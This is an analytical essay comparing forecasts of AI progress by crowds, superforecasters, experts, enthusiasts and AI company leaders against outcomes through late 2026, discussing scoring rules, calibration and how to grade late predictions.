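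Overall, the 69 results fitted that pattern, but only because errors on different topics offset each other. The crowd underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

The analyst doubts that all the questions measured AI's wider influence, so these results may not mean that this influence lagged behind AI's test scores. Some computing questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. The underestimates on benchmarks are therefore better evidence about AI than the overestimates on other questions.

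The Metaculus crowd's forecasts about AI were only slightly better than chance. They scored an average of 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17. Forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead, and questions with more forecasters did not get better forecasts.

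The average may be low only because these questions were hard. In a smaller series from 2019 and 2020, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on numerical questions about AI, but the questions were different.

### Olympiad gold

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 allows a more direct comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. (The 169 participants appear to have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives these two numbers the other way round, as Hadshar does.)

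AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
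| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Someone who answers 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups did very badly on the Brier scale, where the worst possible score is 1, and the experts' advantage looks small. Under the logarithmic rule, the gap between the two groups' scores depends on the ratio of their probabilities. The experts gave the result 3.7 times as much probability, so they scored 1.32 better.

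If AI had not reached gold level, the superforecasters would have scored better than the experts, but only by 0.007 on the Brier scale and 0.07 on the logarithmic one. So the experts gained far more from their extra six percentage points of probability than they risked losing.

The experts also gave more probability to what happened on three benchmarks.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
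|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These low probabilities don't necessarily mean the forecasts were bad, because a well-calibrated forecaster who divides her probability among many possible scores gives each one a small share. The comparison between the groups is more informative. Taking the geometric mean over these three benchmarks and the olympiad, the experts gave the actual results about 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

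### Why the two groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this difference could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* calls this "overall performance parity".

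Most of the questions were not about AI, and the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

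In all these cases, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which helped them with technologies that developed slowly but hurt them with AI. If this tendency explains the results, the superforecasters' good overall record is weak evidence of their accuracy on AI, and the experts' better forecasts about AI may be due as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of the field.

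Expecting little change was a good strategy for the 38 questions as a whole. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend. Participants were far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile in the tournament.

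### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely forecast benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. It recruited them mostly through its newsletter and X, and they are not a representative sample of any profession. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared their forecasts with the results.

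| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

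(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code an AI starts with and 1 is the level set by human experts.)

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, partly by luck in both cases. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those given after it was about 10% too high. The combined median was more accurate than either.

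The RE-Bench result is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that two other models might have done better if someone had tested them, in which case the forecast was too low.

Forecasts for Cybench scores were off by 20 percentage points, a larger error than on any other benchmark. Some forecasters said the tasks looked hard but didn't check how fast scores had been rising. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were good at hacking.

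The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that companies were competing on this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they are well above zero. These arguments were sensible, but Epoch AI still finds the overestimate puzzling. In its own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so for a forecast of 88% to come true, a single model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

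A small crowd on Metaculus overestimated AI's performance on FrontierMath by much more. The median forecast on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) was 65.7%, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. The result was about 25 points below the median and well outside that range. Only 15 people had forecast, so this is weak evidence about Metaculus users in general, but it shows that forecasters can overestimate AI even in mathematics, where it has surprised many people.

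### The panel's forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in mid-2025, and most of its questions are still open. But on several of them, AI has already passed the level the panel expected for the end of 2026.

Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most of the others, forecast in or after August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. The score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group, made up of self-selected enthusiasts, had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so it was far more accurate than the panel on this benchmark.

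Todd blames part of his error on misreading percentages. If scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks trivial. A forecaster who instead adds two points a year will be far too low within a few years. Todd also set some forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, because he thought the faster trend might not last.

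The panel made a similar error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of its hard problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but that score will still count when the forecasts are judged.

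Todd reports a different result for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025. Neither source explains the difference, but it probably arises because the test is so small. A reader points out in a comment under the institute's article that the hard set contained only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. Eight out of 15 is 53%, so Todd may have counted another model or test run that solved three more. Or he may have used the score for easier problems, since 53% was the best result on the medium set when the benchmark was new.

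The exact percentage means little with so few problems. A forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would get five or more right about 16% of the time, and because the best score counts, each new model adds another chance of a high score by luck. Even so, within months AI had solved as many problems as the median expert had expected it to solve by 2030.

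In April and May 2026, panelists forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The best figure for 80% success was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

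That result was above the public's median and slightly below the other two. The superforecasters' median would be right only if the record rose by no more than 13% in the remaining seven months, after doubling in less than three weeks. Todd had predicted about six hours, and in October he still considered that on track.

The panel's forecasts for distant years can score well even when their timing is wrong. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed the panel in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would at least help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the 2026 Navier–Stokes proof counts, that forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But the proof came within a year of the survey, and the forecast implies only about a 6% chance of success in that first year, assuming the same chance each year.

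AI is also catching up with superforecasters at forecasting. In another LEAP survey, superforecasters predicted when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, the company that organises superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to reports that they were bullish about this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on the test. The results were statistically indistinguishable, so they do not show that AI is ahead. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models could not compete with the best people.

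### Revenue, risk and public opinion

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue more consistently than almost anything else. The AI Digest group's median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year.)

Epoch AI considered whether people had misread the question as being about total sales in 2025, which would be lower. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full-year total, so misreading was probably not the main cause of the low forecasts. A better explanation is that the survey gave a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many people expected revenue to double or triple,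 and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew almost fivefold.

Superforecasters on the LEAP panel made the same kind of error a year later. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of the year may be too high.

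The AI Digest group also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65% for the same change in the autonomy rating, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. On the weapons question, many forecasters doubted that AI could invent a new threat and paid too little attention to a second way of reaching the high rating, giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

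The public worried about technology less than the group expected. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Some forecasters who gave much higher numbers had expected the public to notice job losses and safety fears caused by AI.

Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Todd says most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there have been none. But they underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

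### Were the intervals wide enough?

A forecaster who gives a wide enough range hasn't necessarily made a mistake if her median turns out to be wrong. Late in 2024, Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, invited readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, mostly by giving ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. Carlini (2025) concluded, before any of the outcomes were known, that these ranges were much too narrow.

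Forecasters whose ranges don't overlap can't all be right, so overconfidence can show before the result is known. One question asked what share of human contestants AI would beat in a programming competition, and anyone unsure could have given a range as wide as 0% to 100%. No possible result lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the respondents will be wrong. If their ranges were well calibrated, only about a tenth would be.

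Carlini saw overconfidence across the questions, both among people who expected a lot from AI and among those who expected very little. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others were sure that AI would still do worse than half of the contestants in a programming competition, although he thinks OpenAI's o1 model could probably already beat half of them when they answered.

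The overlap test cannot show which respondents were overconfident, and it would miss overconfidence in a group whose ranges were all narrow but similar. It therefore gives only a lower bound on the error.

The AI Digest survey had known outcomes and produced much better results, with 80% intervals.

| Question | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
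| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the result, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. The intervals were optional, and only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid one, so those who did may have been more used to thinking about uncertainty. They also forecast only one year ahead. The 906 intervals cover just seven outcomes, so one more surprise as large as the one on revenue would have noticeably lowered the 77% figure.

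In the Open Philanthropy tournament, the Metaculus crowd gave too little probability to very slow progress. When progress fell short of the crowd's median forecast, the result was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

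### A scenario that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described how AI might advance through 2027 and end in superintelligence. It included many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later graded these in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. A value of 1 means that progress kept pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

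By February 2026, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, events that took a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. A July update, based on more data, raised the figure to about 75%, which would reduce the 18 months to 16. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% from the same group.

The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average their results. The 65% figure weights predictions by category. A simple average of the individual predictions made in February gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the 65% figure, which is less favorable to them.

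| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Value of the leading AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Its annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

SWE-bench was the clearest case of slow progress. The best score was predicted to rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5. The authors also now think AI sped up software research less in early 2025 than they had believed, so the speed-up is behind their forecasts.

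Their prediction for METR's time horizon is harder to grade because the original graph, the only version readers saw in April 2025, contained an error. Progress was only 66% as fast as that graph implied, but 104% as fast as a central path from their forecasting model at the time.

Even *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast eventually proved too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by Todd's account Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

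The authors graded themselves, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so others can check the work. Unlike the other forecasts here, their scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, not their median. They thought delays were more likely than even faster progress, so they should have expected the world to lag somewhat behind the scenario.

### Which outsiders did best?

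In October 2026, Todd compared the main groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the general public, but they also underestimated the pace of progress. He considered *AI 2027* among the most accurate of the outside forecasts. Todd himself had made five formal forecasts for LEAP. Three of the results fell within his intervals and two were far above them.

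The ranking fits the results of Steinhardt's second contest and of the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. But Todd compared the groups' forecasts about different things rather than scoring their answers to a common set of questions. He also chose which predictions to include, and most were about benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done best. People who expected slower progress would have looked more accurate if he had included SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

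Superforecasters may also be starting to expect faster AI progress. In the LEAP survey of late 2025, their forecasts were mostly similar to the experts', though the experts tended to expect more progress where the two groups differed. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

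## How have developers' own predictions turned out?

Leaders of AI companies have made few predictions that anyone can check, because most of their statements lack a firm date or a clear event. The predictions below come closest to being checkable. Each delay is measured from the latest date the speaker's prediction allowed.

| Speaker and date | Exact words | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Delay |
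|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Not reached | 11 months so far |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Common at some AI companies in 2025, at others in 2026 | None to six months |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | At Anthropic, about half of merged code in October 2025 and over 80% in May 2026 | About eight months at Anthropic |
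| Anthropic, March 2025 | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" (of powerful AI) | About March 2027 | Partly met | Not yet due |
| Altman, June 2025 | "systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | AI solved famous open problems in mathematics | None |
| Altman, October 2025 | "intern-level research assistant by September 2026" | September 2026 | OpenAI announced success on 6 September | None, by OpenAI's own measurements |
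| Musk, August 2026 | "at a superhuman level by the end of next year" (of anything digital) | End of 2027 | Open | Not yet due |

(The wording of the research-assistant goal comes from Bellan's report of Altman's announcement.)

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He said that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant, and whether he was right depends mostly on that.

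If he meant everyone's code, he was far off at the deadline. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade him, and it gave him an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Science* that supports the same conclusion. The study found in January 2026 that AI was writing about 29% of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

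That share may have risen a lot since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, notes that GitHub received about one billion commits, or saved changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. If people still made one billion a year and AI made the rest, AI's share would be about 93%. This is weak evidence, since agents may save their work in smaller pieces than people do, and much of it may never reach a product.

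The generous reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's code. In an October 2025 interview, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, then, when the interviewer checked, said that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the prediction even on this reading. It estimated that Claude was writing about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if scripts run once and thrown away were included.

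According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Other software had automatically generated some of the rest. If Claude's share was 82% and the automatic code made up 9%, Claude would have written 82 of every 91 lines written by Claude or a person, which is 90%. So the 90% prediction came true at Anthropic roughly on time if scripts count, and about eight months late if only merged code counts.

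People can misread even a prediction that comes true. If AI writes 90% of the code and programmers write the other 10% as fast as before, output should rise tenfold. Anthropic's engineers did merge eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In one calculation, METR (2026) puts the gain for its researchers at 2.33 to 2.66 times. METR adds that the true figure could be lower, because AI may write wordier code than people do and researchers may now produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

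### Agents and interns

Altman made his claim about agents in a January 2025 blog post, adding that they might "materially change the output of companies". On a strict reading, that did not happen in 2025. The economy showed no large effect, and AI assisted with only about 6% of work tasks by the end of the year. OpenAI's own researchers were slow to adopt agents too. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and that agents' total running time passed the staff's total working time only after the beginning of June.

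However, Altman wrote only of the "first" agents. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it. Read generously, the prediction is true if even one company's output changed, though a strict reading requires a change across many companies. Because Altman said "may", he could defend the sentence even if no agent had done any work.

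OpenAI's research intern was a company goal rather than a forecast. OpenAI defined the intern as a system for well-defined tasks under human direction, and did the measuring itself. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

A stricter judge would object that the agents often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need guidance too, so these interventions don't disprove the claim. OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The most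 useful evidence would compare how often agents and human interns finish the same multi-day tasks, and how much help each needs.

### Smarter than any human

Musk's prediction for 2025 failed on any ordinary reading, because no AI at the end of that year could outdo the most capable people at all kinds of mental work. The most generous reading would require only that AI beat everyone at something important and difficult. AI arguably did this in mathematics, but not until September 2026.

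Musk has since repeated the prediction with later dates, first in January 2026 and again on 31 August, when he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk essentially just moved the date back two years. The new claim does leave out physical work, but its date was still 16 months away, compared with 20 months for his April 2024 prediction.

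Both times, Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars, and Musk did not reply. To make the bet, they would have had to agree on what "smarter" means.

### Powerful AI, now falling due

Anthropic gave several versions of its forecast for powerful AI in March 2025. The best-known one, from its website, is that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". But in the document it sent to the White House, Anthropic (2025) made the much weaker claim that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Four days later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields were two, three, or "maybe four" years away. He put his confidence at 70% or 80%.

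If powerful AI has not arrived by spring 2027, the website's version of the prediction will have been wrong. No outcome could prove the White House version wrong. The deadline for Amodei's spoken version is March 2029.

Anthropic's definition has four parts, and AI has made very uneven progress on them:

- **Nobel-level ability in most disciplines.** AI has reached it in mathematics. In biology, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark points to viruses and drug candidates that researchers designed with AI's help, which is a long way from an AI that does a Nobel laureate's work.
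- **Use of every digital interface.** Current models work directly inside ordinary software, so this part is largely met.
- **Independent work lasting hours, days or weeks.** METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, at a 50% success rate. Anthropic expects tasks lasting weeks to come within reach in 2027.
- **Control of laboratory equipment and robots.** Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, says that AI can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely.

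If the forecast requires all four at once, powerful AI is not here yet. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue. A generous judge could argue that powerful AI has arrived, citing mathematics and Clark's statement that the singularity has begun. The test should be whether one system can do first-rate work in several sciences, for weeks, without people choosing its problems. A model that Anthropic has not released might come closer, but it is unclear whether "emerge" in the forecast means emerge publicly.

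Anthropic's leaders now give later dates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. A page on Anthropic's website from this summer gives the date only as "in the next few years". Redwood Research worried in 2025 that the company would not promptly admit that its forecast was wrong. Anthropic has since revised the date, but has presented it as a new estimate rather than a correction.

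Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is small for a forecast made ten years ahead, but it can be as long as the entire forecast period for one made two years ahead.

### When six months become 18

Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, whatever they said would happen in six months would take six to 18 months.

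The rule works well for Amodei's claim about code. The window of six to 18 months from 10 March 2025 runs from 10 September 2025 to 10 September 2026. Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic, by the count above, probably reached 90% around May 2026, which is within that window.

For predictions that look more than six months ahead, the rule could mean either that everything takes one to three times as long as promised or that everything arrives up to a year late. The table uses the first version and the more generous reading of each claim, except that it dates Altman's agents by when they became heavily used at OpenAI.

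| Prediction | Promised wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of code (at Anthropic) | 6 months | About 14 months | 2.3 |
| Altman, agents at work (at OpenAI) | 12 months | About 17 months | 1.4 |
| Altman, novel insights | 19 months | At most 15 months | 0.8 or less |
| OpenAI, research intern | 11 months | 10 months | 0.9 |
| Musk, smarter than any human | 20 months | Over 31 months | Over 1.5 |

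Only two predictions here contradict the first version of the rule, and both came true slightly early. The four predictions that have come true took on average about 1.4 times as long as promised. That average leaves out Musk's prediction because it hasn't come true, so it makes the leaders look more punctual than they were.

The two versions also give different deadlines for Musk's prediction. If predicted developments arrive up to a year late, his deadline would be the end of December 2026. If they take up to three times as long as predicted, it would be April 2029. For Anthropic's powerful AI, the corresponding deadlines would be March 2028 and March 2031.

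The rule is also easy to satisfy, because a window whose end is three times as far away as its start will contain many outcomes. Todd proposed the rule after seeing how most of these predictions had turned out, so predictions still open in October 2026 will test it more fairly. One of them will reach its deadline very soon. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI would take over most software engineers' work within six to twelve months, according to Zeroshot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*.

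### Missed, or merely late?

Public scorecards are much harsher than Todd. By 4 September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, including all three made by developers (Amodei, Musk and Altman). The only hit, AI's gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, was not a developer's prediction. In March, Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) counted no clean wins and three clear failures, and called the predictions marketing.

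Todd and the scorecards can both be right. According to evidence from Anthropic, AI was not writing 90% of merged code in September 2025 but was probably close to doing so eight months later. The prediction is a miss if judged only on whether it came true by the deadline, but a delay of about eight months is small compared with the decades by which AI researchers misjudged mathematics.

Hit-or-miss scoring treats a prediction that comes true a week late the same as one that never comes true. It suits someone who relied on the predicted date, such as a manager who cancelled hiring because they expected AI to write the code soon. Delay scoring suits someone who wants to know roughly how much time is left. But a failed prediction can stay "late" indefinitely, so delay scoring needs a cut-off after which the prediction counts as failed.

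### Which predictions get counted

AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions about AI, which tend to be bolder and so fail more often. Its 11 entries do not include Altman's forecast that AI would produce novel insights in 2026, which came true. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sorts its entries only into "falsified" and "open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so it cannot be used to measure how often predictions fail.

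Cautious predictions attract less attention, even when they are wrong. The day after Amodei spoke, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly disagreed, saying AI might write 20% to 30% of code, not 90% (Fortune, 2025). Krishna's estimate was right for American Python code on GitHub in January 2026, but for Anthropic's code it was too low by more than Amodei's was too high. Anyone who scored Amodei's prediction but not Krishna's would conclude only that chief executives expect too much.

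Todd's verdict depends on selection too, because he looked at a period when AI advanced unusually fast. A longer period or a different technology could give a much worse result. In almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk said that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. They took at least ten times as long as he first predicted, far outside Todd's window.

### Why nobody can check the leaders' calibration

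Most of these leaders gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. When Amodei said "I think we'll be there", he might have been nearly certain, or have thought it only slightly more likely than not.

The difference matters a great deal for how we judge the misses. If a leader gives the date by which he sees a 50% chance, he should miss half of his deadlines. The next table shows what the scorecard's three misses would mean under different assumptions, treating them as independent. (A lower Brier score is better.)

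| Probability each leader had in mind | Brier score for each miss | Chance of three misses out of three, if well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 65% | 0.42 | About 4% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.1% |

Three misses in a row would be mildly unlucky if the leaders had given each prediction a 50% chance, but strong evidence of overconfidence if they had given each one 90%. We can't tell from the leaders' wording which probability they had in mind, and Altman's "may" could mean well below 50%. The misses are also not really independent, since one slow year for AI agents could have delayed all three.

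Amodei gave a range of three to six months but no probability, so Redwood Research supplied one. It assumed that his median was about four and a half months and that he saw about a 65% chance of the prediction coming true within six months. That gives his prediction a Brier score of 0.42. Redwood added that its own forecast would have beaten his by slightly more than one bit, meaning that it gave slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. Because the 65% is Redwood's guess, the score reflects Redwood's interpretation as much as Amodei's judgement.

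Developers rarely make forecasts that can be scored, but Amodei gave a 70% or 80% chance of Nobel-level models within four years. At the midpoint of 75%, his Brier score will be 0.06 if they arrive by March 2029 and 0.56 if they don't. Either score would rest on one forecast, which is too few to judge his calibration.

Company leaders could easily fix this by publishing probabilities for precise events over the next 3 to 12 months, such as AI completing a particular software task alone. Redwood asked Anthropic for roughly this kind of forecast. It also worried that its own criticism might discourage such predictions, because chief executives can avoid being scored by making no checkable predictions.

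## Does accuracy over one to three years tell us who is right about arrival dates?

The people who forecast recent AI progress best mostly expected more of it than others did. Their record supports their early dates for human-level AI only if three assumptions hold: benchmark results are evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, there are enough independent results to separate skill from luck, and skill at forecasting next year carries over to forecasting the 2040s.

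A little evidence suggests that crowd forecasts made three years ahead can be about as accurate as those made one year ahead. In one tally of Metaculus questions, forecasts made a year before a question resolved had an average Brier score of 0.145, and those made three years before had 0.133 (lower is better). But the three-year figure comes from only 57 questions, which may have been easier than the 334 behind the one-year figure. Only eight questions had forecasts from five years ahead, and Metaculus is too young to have any from twenty years ahead.

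### Same benchmarks, different dates

Epoch AI split respondents to the AI Digest survey into those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and those who expected it later, then compared how accurately the two groups had forecast benchmark scores for 2025.

| Expected HLMI | Mean score (higher is better) | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | −0.014 | 0.023 |
| After 2030 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

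Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so these differences are tiny. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap between the means at least this large about 39% of the time.

People who predicted early arrival dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This probably did little to improve their accuracy, because the 2025 results were above the typical forecast on some benchmarks and below it on others.

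Even if one side had clearly predicted benchmark scores better, that might not have settled the argument about dates. A result favours one forecaster over another only if they gave it different probabilities, and people can expect the same scores while disagreeing about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI.

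RE-Bench, for example, measures skill at machine-learning research, but its tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and seldom require working on several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many experiments running in parallel. Lifland and Erdil could therefore both correctly predict a top score on RE-Bench, and neither would have reason to change his mind about the other's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

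The survey also included few people who expected HLMI late. Half expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group still expected it in the 2030s. The comparison is mostly between people whose dates are a few years apart, so it can't show whether someone who expects HLMI in 2060 forecasts benchmarks any worse.

Questions about AI's usefulness would separate the two camps better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the pace predicted by people who expect transformative AI soon, but more useful only at the pace predicted by those who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except that AI companies' revenue, a fairly direct measure of usefulness, grew much faster than even this optimistic group expected.

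### Forty questions or three?

Forecast errors on AI questions tend to be correlated, since one strong model can exceed many forecasts at once. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n errors is as noisy as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Independent questions that 40 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 |
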